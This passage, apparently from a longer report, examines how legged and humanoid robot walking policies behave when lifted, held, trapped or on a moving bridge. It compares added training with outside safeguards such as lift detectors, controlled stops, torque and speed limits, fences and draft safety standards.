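On the real G1, the policy succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts under boards, furniture and piles of objects. It succeeded in only 7 of 29 attempts when the pile included a ladder, compared with 88 of 121 in the other scenes. The ladder was harder because an arm could slip between the rungs, and a rung then hooked the forearm as the robot rose. Lu, Yu and colleagues note that training with a single plate does not cover a trapped limb.

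Some researchers do start training from a trapped state, but with wheeled robots. In *Escape Without a Recipe*, Promit, Chakma and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Mars rover to drive out of loose soil. It escaped in 62.5% of trials, while the best of ten scripted manoeuvres worked in 7 of 32, or 22%. Escape rates ranged from 28% to 81% across five training runs, and the researchers have not tested the policy on a physical rover.

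A developer could imitate a vine with a simple spring that pulls back on the shin, much like the simulated rope in *HAFO*. Training with this spring would teach the policy to keep its balance while something holds a leg. But a spring fixed to one point on the shin can't slide off, so the policy could not learn the movement that freed Yim and colleagues' robot. To teach that movement, the simulated vine would need to slide along the leg and come loose at the foot.

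## Should omitted conditions be added to training or handled by other safeguards?

Training on an omitted condition usually helps if developers can simulate it. Robots with policies trained on a simulated rope hung calmly from a real one, and a robot with a policy trained under a simulated plate got up from beneath real boards and furniture in most attempts. But developers first have to think of the condition, simulate it well enough and decide what the robot should do. All of this is hard when a person has their arms around the robot.

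Safeguards outside the policy, such as an emergency stop or a fence, can also protect people in conditions that nobody foresaw. Their main weakness is that a legged robot falls over when it stops balancing. A robot that works near people therefore probably needs both added training and outside safeguards, and developers must decide which conditions each should handle.

### Training on a moving bridge

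Walking simulators usually keep the floor still. In *Bridge the Gap* (2025), Stasica, Bick and colleagues trained a Unitree Go2 to cross a floor that moves up and down, then tested it on a 13.24 m steel and concrete research bridge that bounces about twice a second.

The experiment covered 15 policies, one for each combination of five gaits and three training conditions. The simulated bridge was rigid in one condition and oscillated in the other two. One of the oscillating conditions rewarded keeping the trunk at a constant height above the moving deck, and the other rewarded a constant height above the ground below. All 15 policies also trained with ordinary randomization, including friction, mass, delay, soft ground and pushes.

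The simulated deck moved at between 0.75 and 7.5 Hz. Its acceleration had to stay below gravity, because otherwise the deck would drop away faster than the robot could fall. For a deck that moves up and down by an amplitude $A$ at frequency $f$, this means:

$$A(2\pi f)^2 < g$$

The largest allowed amplitude is therefore 44 cm at 0.75 Hz, 6 cm at 2 Hz and 4 mm at 7.5 Hz. The paper gives the real bridge's movement as about ±10 cm, which would exceed the limit at 2 Hz, but that figure may be the total travel rather than the amplitude.

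In simulation, the policy trained on a rigid bridge walked too slowly on the oscillating one and drifted sideways fast enough to leave the deck within 10 seconds. The policies trained on oscillation walked mostly straight. On the real bridge, they also moved more steadily, and those that kept a constant height above the deck put the least force through the feet. An operator corrected any sideways drift in the real trials, so those trials don't show how often each policy would have fallen off.

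The extra training had costs. On a still deck in simulation, the policies trained on oscillation drifted sideways, while the one trained on a rigid bridge did not. They also used more power. Averaged over all gaits, on both the still and the moving bridge, the policies used:

| Training condition | Average power |
|---|---|
| Rigid bridge | 84 W |
| Oscillating, constant height above the ground | 90 W |
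| Oscillating, constant height above the deck | 100 W |

Stasica and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of these differences may be chance. The real bridge moves at only one frequency, so the rest of the training range remains untested on hardware. The simulation left out the robot's effect on the bridge, but the real robot's trot, at about four steps a second, could set the bridge moving.

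The bridge is well suited to training because its movement follows a simple formula and the robot should clearly keep walking. Neither is true when a person picks the robot up.

### Similar readings, different causes

If a humanoid with its centre of mass 0.8 m above its ankles leans forward by 0.10 radians (6 degrees) and starts to topple, its lean reaches 0.16 radians after 0.3 seconds. A person tipping the robot forward at a steady 0.2 radians per second would produce the same change in the same time. The falling robot turns faster at the end, but a person could match that too by tipping it faster.

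The falling robot should step forward. The other should probably stay still, because a sudden step could hit the person who is laying it down. A policy that receives the same readings in both cases has to respond in the same way. If $p$ is the probability that the robot is really falling, stepping is the better choice when:

$$p\,C_{\text{fall}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{step}}$$

$C_{\text{fall}}$ is the penalty for failing to step during a fall, and $C_{\text{step}}$ is the penalty for stepping when someone is holding the robot. In the earlier reward example, the penalty for a fall was 99 points. If the penalty for an unwanted step is 5, the policy does best to step whenever $p$ is above 4.8%, so it would learn to step even if a person were holding the robot in 19 of every 20 such cases.

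The joints can help tell the two cases apart. A policy that knows its previous command $q^{*}_{t-1}$ and the present joint angle $q_t$ can calculate how far the joint fell short:

$$e_t = q^{*}_{t-1} - q_t$$

As in the earlier hoist example, a knee that carries weight stops well short of its target, and the gap nearly disappears when someone supports that weight. A single reading can't distinguish this from a normal step, because the gap also shrinks in a leg that is swinging forward. A history of readings shows whether both legs have stayed unloaded for longer than a step allows.

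In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) tested how much a Unitree G1 can learn from its joints alone. They trained walking policies with and without the inertial sensor that measures tilt and rotation, and pushed the simulated robot.

| What the policy receives besides joint readings | Survived pushes | Speed error | Error in estimating body motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor and previous command | 96.1% | 0.34 m/s | 0.21 |
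| Previous command only | 90.4% | 0.39 m/s | 0.33 |
| Neither | 89.1% | 0.44 m/s | 0.41 |

The last column shows how well a separate network could reconstruct the robot's tilt, rotation and speed from the same inputs. Previous commands clearly improved that reconstruction but made little difference to survival, and the gap between 90.4% and 89.1% could be chance.

Bhatt and colleagues also trained the robot to find a football with its foot and trap it, without cameras. Given the last five readings, which cover 0.1 seconds, the policy succeeded in 92.9% of simulated trials. A policy that also received the ball's position succeeded in 99.8%. A third policy, trained to imitate the informed one from joint and body readings alone, averaged 31%, probably because the informed policy goes straight to the ball and never demonstrates how to search by touch.

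Training a robot to detect when someone is holding it could be a problem. Many developers train a walking policy by having it imitate one that receives more information, which would not need to check for a hold and so would not demonstrate how. A robot that does learn to check might do so by moving its limbs, which could hurt the person holding it.

Developers can also give the policy an estimate of what is touching the robot. In the football task, feeding the estimated ball position back to the policy gave a success rate of 99.3% in the best of five training runs, but results varied widely and averaged 86.5%. An estimate of outside force, like the one in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, could show that something is pulling the robot upward with 100 N, but not whether a person is steadying the robot or about to carry it away.

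### What should a held robot do?

Even if a policy could detect that someone was holding the robot, an ordinary walking reward would give it little guidance. If a robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s is held in place, Rudin and colleagues' speed term gives it 0.018 of a possible 1 however it moves its legs. Its leg movements change only the small penalties for torque and jerky movement, which favour keeping still.

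If the person instead holds the robot back while its feet are on the floor, breaking free raises the same term from 0.018 to as much as 1, so the reward would encourage the robot to struggle. A developer who added both kinds of hold to training without changing the reward could unintentionally get a robot that stays calm when held in the air but struggles when held on the ground.

| Behaviour | Where it suits | Where it goes wrong |
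|---|---|---|
| Go limp, with the motors only resisting movement | carrying the robot, freeing a trapped hand | the robot collapses if its feet were carrying weight |
| Hold a fixed pose | hanging from a hoist | stiff limbs can trap a finger or arm |
| Yield to the force | letting a person move an arm aside | a leg gives way when it should take weight |

If a 35 kg humanoid goes limp while a person is steadying it by the arms, that person may suddenly have to carry most of its 343 N weight. Going limp is also a bad choice if the person drops the robot, because a fall from 30 cm takes about 0.25 seconds, which leaves time for only 12 commands.

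A robot could combine these behaviours by changing its stiffness. For lifting a suitcase, Bhatt and colleagues let one version of their policy scale each joint's torque by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tau = \alpha\,\big[k_p(q^{*}-q) - k_d\dot{q}\big]$$

Scaling joint stiffness by $\alpha$ lets the robot keep its joints soft while it feels for the handle and stiffen them while it lifts. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, bending a knee with a stiffness of 100 Nm/rad by half a radian takes 5 Nm instead of 50. A held robot could keep its legs soft in the same way and stiffen them when its feet touch the floor.

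The developer still has to choose a reward that encourages the desired response. *HAFO* rewards a robot on a rope for keeping its legs still, while developers of compliant controllers reward arms that give way. An adult carrying a robot dog may want it to stay still, but a child whose fingers are caught behind its knee needs the joint to give way.

### Why the list of conditions never ends

After adding lifting to training, a developer could add cases where the robot is carried under one arm or dragged by a foot, a dog bites its leg, or a blanket covers its cameras. Covering combinations would take more work, since ten conditions make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. A policy may cope with many combinations it has not practised, but someone has to test it to find out which ones.

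An IEEE study group on humanoids (2025) describes the same difficulty for testing. Because a humanoid's stability depends heavily on its control software, standard tests that covered every untried combination of task, robot and surroundings would be "at the limits of practicability".

Adding conditions can also make ordinary walking worse, as it did on the still bridge deck, though the rope training in *HAFO* did not noticeably do so. The effect may depend on whether the policy can tell the conditions apart and use a separate behaviour for each.

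It makes sense to first add conditions to training that are common and easy to simulate. Suspension from a hoist is a good candidate because many humanoids hang from one every time they start up. Vines and struggling people are much harder to simulate, so developers may have to rely on other safeguards for them for longer.

The list can also grow after a robot goes on sale. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes plans to monitor the company's robots at work for conditions it did not anticipate during development. As with Boston Dynamics' fleet, a condition can be added only after a robot has encountered it.

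### Detecting a lift and switching mode

A developer can add a separate rule that detects when the robot is lifted and turns off the walking policy, instead of training the policy to handle lifting. Robot football teams have long used such rules. In the RoboCup league for small NAO humanoids, people lift robots off the pitch during matches, and teams have used pressure sensors in the feet to detect that a robot has left the ground and stop its walk.

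The simplest rule is to switch away from the walking policy when all the feet have carried no load for longer than a normal step allows. A walking humanoid always has a foot on the floor, so it can switch after about a tenth of a second. A robot that jumps 30 cm high is in the air for half a second, so it has to wait longer than that. While it waits, the walking policy sends 25 more commands to the legs.

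Such a rule can also fail to detect that someone has picked up the robot. If a person carries a robot dog with one of its feet pressed against their hip, a foot sensor may register a load as if the robot were standing. Detectors that assume normal walking can do much worse outdoors, as the low detection rate for entanglements in the forest showed.

A false alarm is dangerous too, because damping mode can't hold up a standing robot. If a knee carries 30 Nm and $k_d$ is 10 Nm·s per radian, the knee folds at about 3 radians per second, and the robot hits the floor in well under a second.

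A detector that checks 50 times a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, the robot collapses about every five and a half hours. To limit false alarms to one in 300 hours, roughly the time between falls assumed earlier for Spot, at most one decision in 54 million can be a false alarm. Requiring several positive readings in a row helps, but it delays the response to a real lift.

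A broader detector could flag any unfamiliar state. For example, a second network could predict the next sensor readings and raise an alarm when the actual readings are very different. This would not require a list of conditions, but the alarm would not show what was wrong, so the robot would need one fallback that is safe in every unfamiliar state. Going limp would not qualify, because it is reasonable when someone is holding the robot but dangerous when the robot is halfway up a staircase.

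An automatic switch can also make lifting a robot more dangerous. MYBOTSHOP describes a standing mode on the Unitree H1 in which the robot starts stepping if a disturbance upsets its balance. This is useful after a push, but it could also start the legs moving while a person is lifting the robot.

### Stopping without falling

An emergency stop on a factory robot arm can lock the joints and cut the power, because the arm is bolted to the floor. IEEE's study group points out that a humanoid with locked joints and no power isn't necessarily safe. If a rigid, uniform body 1.8 m tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at:

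$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3\times 9.81\times 1.8} \approx 7.3\ \text{m/s}$$

A real robot usually bends as it falls, so this is only a guide. Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Makers told the newspaper they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

A safeguard can create a new hazard, as Agility found with its humanoid Digit. The company first had only a remote emergency stop. It then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell if communication with that controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot, where it does not depend on a radio link, and added a "category 1" stop. This stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid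 robot Digit*.

A robot that shuts down when it loses its remote link can therefore fall on someone. If it keeps running instead, nobody can stop it, as reportedly happened with the humanoid that thrashed on the floor in Beijing in August 2026.

A controlled stop needs working motors and a floor. MYBOTSHOP warns that the H1 falls if either of its batteries runs out, and a controlled stop can't prevent that. If someone is holding the robot in the air, a routine that waits until the robot is standing steadily might never finish, so it would need another way to end.

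The movements that prevent a fall can also hurt people. IEEE's study group notes that safety standards typically forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, but a moving humanoid may need to take a step or swing its arms before it can stop. Neura Robotics, a German company, has tried to make the fall itself safer. Its founder told Mint that the company's 80 kg humanoid collapses onto itself if it can't recover its balance. That would reduce the area where it could hit someone, but a person holding the robot would still be in that area.

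### Limiting torque and speed

Motor limits work whether or not the robot detects its situation. In the earlier example of a held leg, limiting knee torque to 20 Nm instead of 50 Nm would reduce the force at the foot from about 170 N to about 67 N. But a knee that carries 30 Nm while standing would then fold, and recovering from a push often takes much more torque.

Speed limits have a similar drawback. A walking robot's foot spends about half of each stride in the air, so it has to move forward at about twice the speed of the body. Limiting the feet to 1 m/s would limit walking to about 0.5 m/s. But lower speed greatly reduces the leg's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. A leg with a moving mass of 2 kg has 16 joules of kinetic energy at 4 m/s and 1 joule at 1 m/s.

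Limiting only walking speed gives much less protection. In China, new national standards recommend that humanoids move at no more than 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). But a robot flailing in someone's arms may have a body speed of zero while its feet move at 4 m/s.

Developers can also limit the target angles that a policy sends to the motors. For a joint with a stiffness of 100 Nm per radian, keeping each target within 0.2 radians of the joint's actual angle limits the torque from the spring term to 20 Nm. Bhatt and colleagues, like Rudin and colleagues before them, used no such limit.

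A robot could use low limits only when someone is close or when it has left the ground. It would then need to detect those situations and, like any detector, would sometimes miss a lift or raise a false alarm.

### Keeping people at a distance

Manufacturers' rules against lifting a running robot cost nothing, but they work only if people know and follow them. Visitors and children have not read the manual, and an operator may grab a falling robot by reflex. Some start-up procedures require a person to hold the robot, so banning all contact is not practical.

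Fences protect people even if they haven't read the rules. Agility says that every Digit it has deployed has worked behind barriers, but its chief business officer complained to Bloomberg that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg report, describes the company's alternative, a new model called Digit 5 that uses sensors to detect people and can stop or sit down.

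*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, September 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the robot moves aside or waits when someone is further away, and may sit if they come very close.

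Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so it has less far to fall, but it takes time. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel and a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, it has to detect the person from at least 3 m away, which may be impossible at a blind corner. The video does not show how often detection fails, and Agility is still assembling its safety evidence. According to the Bloomberg report, legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones.

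Digit uses its sensors to respond to people before they touch it. The press reports do not describe what it does if someone grabs it while it is kneeling. A robot dog in a family home can't avoid this problem by keeping its distance, because its owners want to be near it.

### What safety standards require

The main new standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1 from the International Organization for Standardization, was still a committee draft in 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, the project was approved in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries and aims to publish the standard around May 2028. The German standards body DIN also lists it as a planned European standard. The European Union's new machinery regulation takes effect in early 2027, more than a year before the standard's target date.

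ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with legs or balancing wheels in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover household robots or robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. It therefore leaves out many of the situations described in earlier sections, such as a child lifting a robot dog or an operator steering a humanoid in front of a crowd.

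The public summary gives the draft's scope but not its requirements, so it does not show whether manufacturers would have to test a robot that someone lifts or restrains. The draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and manufacturers would find it hard to argue that lifting is unforeseeable when their own manuals warn against it.

Other standards and tests cover different parts of the problem:

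| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, in ISO's *Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) | service robots outside industry | revision listed as unpublished in early 2026 |
| ASTM International's *Proposed ASTM Standard Supports Stability Performance of Legged Robots* | how well legged robots withstand disturbances without falling | proposed test method |
| NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* | basic walking and handling tasks | proposal from the US standards institute |
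| Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* | stairs, slopes and obstacles | new international standard |
| China's six national standards for humanoids | perception, planning, movement, handling and simulation tests | in force from April 2027 |

None of the published descriptions mentions a test in which a person lifts or restrains a running robot, but these are summaries and the full documents may include one. The ASTM method comes closest, but a robot that resists every shove in a test can still kick when someone picks it up. IEEE's study group found that the existing ISO 13482 calls for designers to minimize falls, including those from foreseeable misuse. It refers to wheelchair standards for stability tests.

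The usual way of measuring safety is also poorly suited to this problem because it mainly counts failures caused by faulty parts. Standards for industrial robots commonly require safety functions to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot's parts never fail but its policy makes it kick when someone lifts it, and this happens once in 1,000 hours, the robot behaves dangerously a thousand times as often as that limit allows.

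IEEE's study group recommends methods used for self-driving cars, where engineers look for situations in which a system works as designed and still causes harm. To apply these methods to a legged robot, a manufacturer would have to list the ways people might handle the robot and test how it responds to each, whether or not its policy was trained for them.
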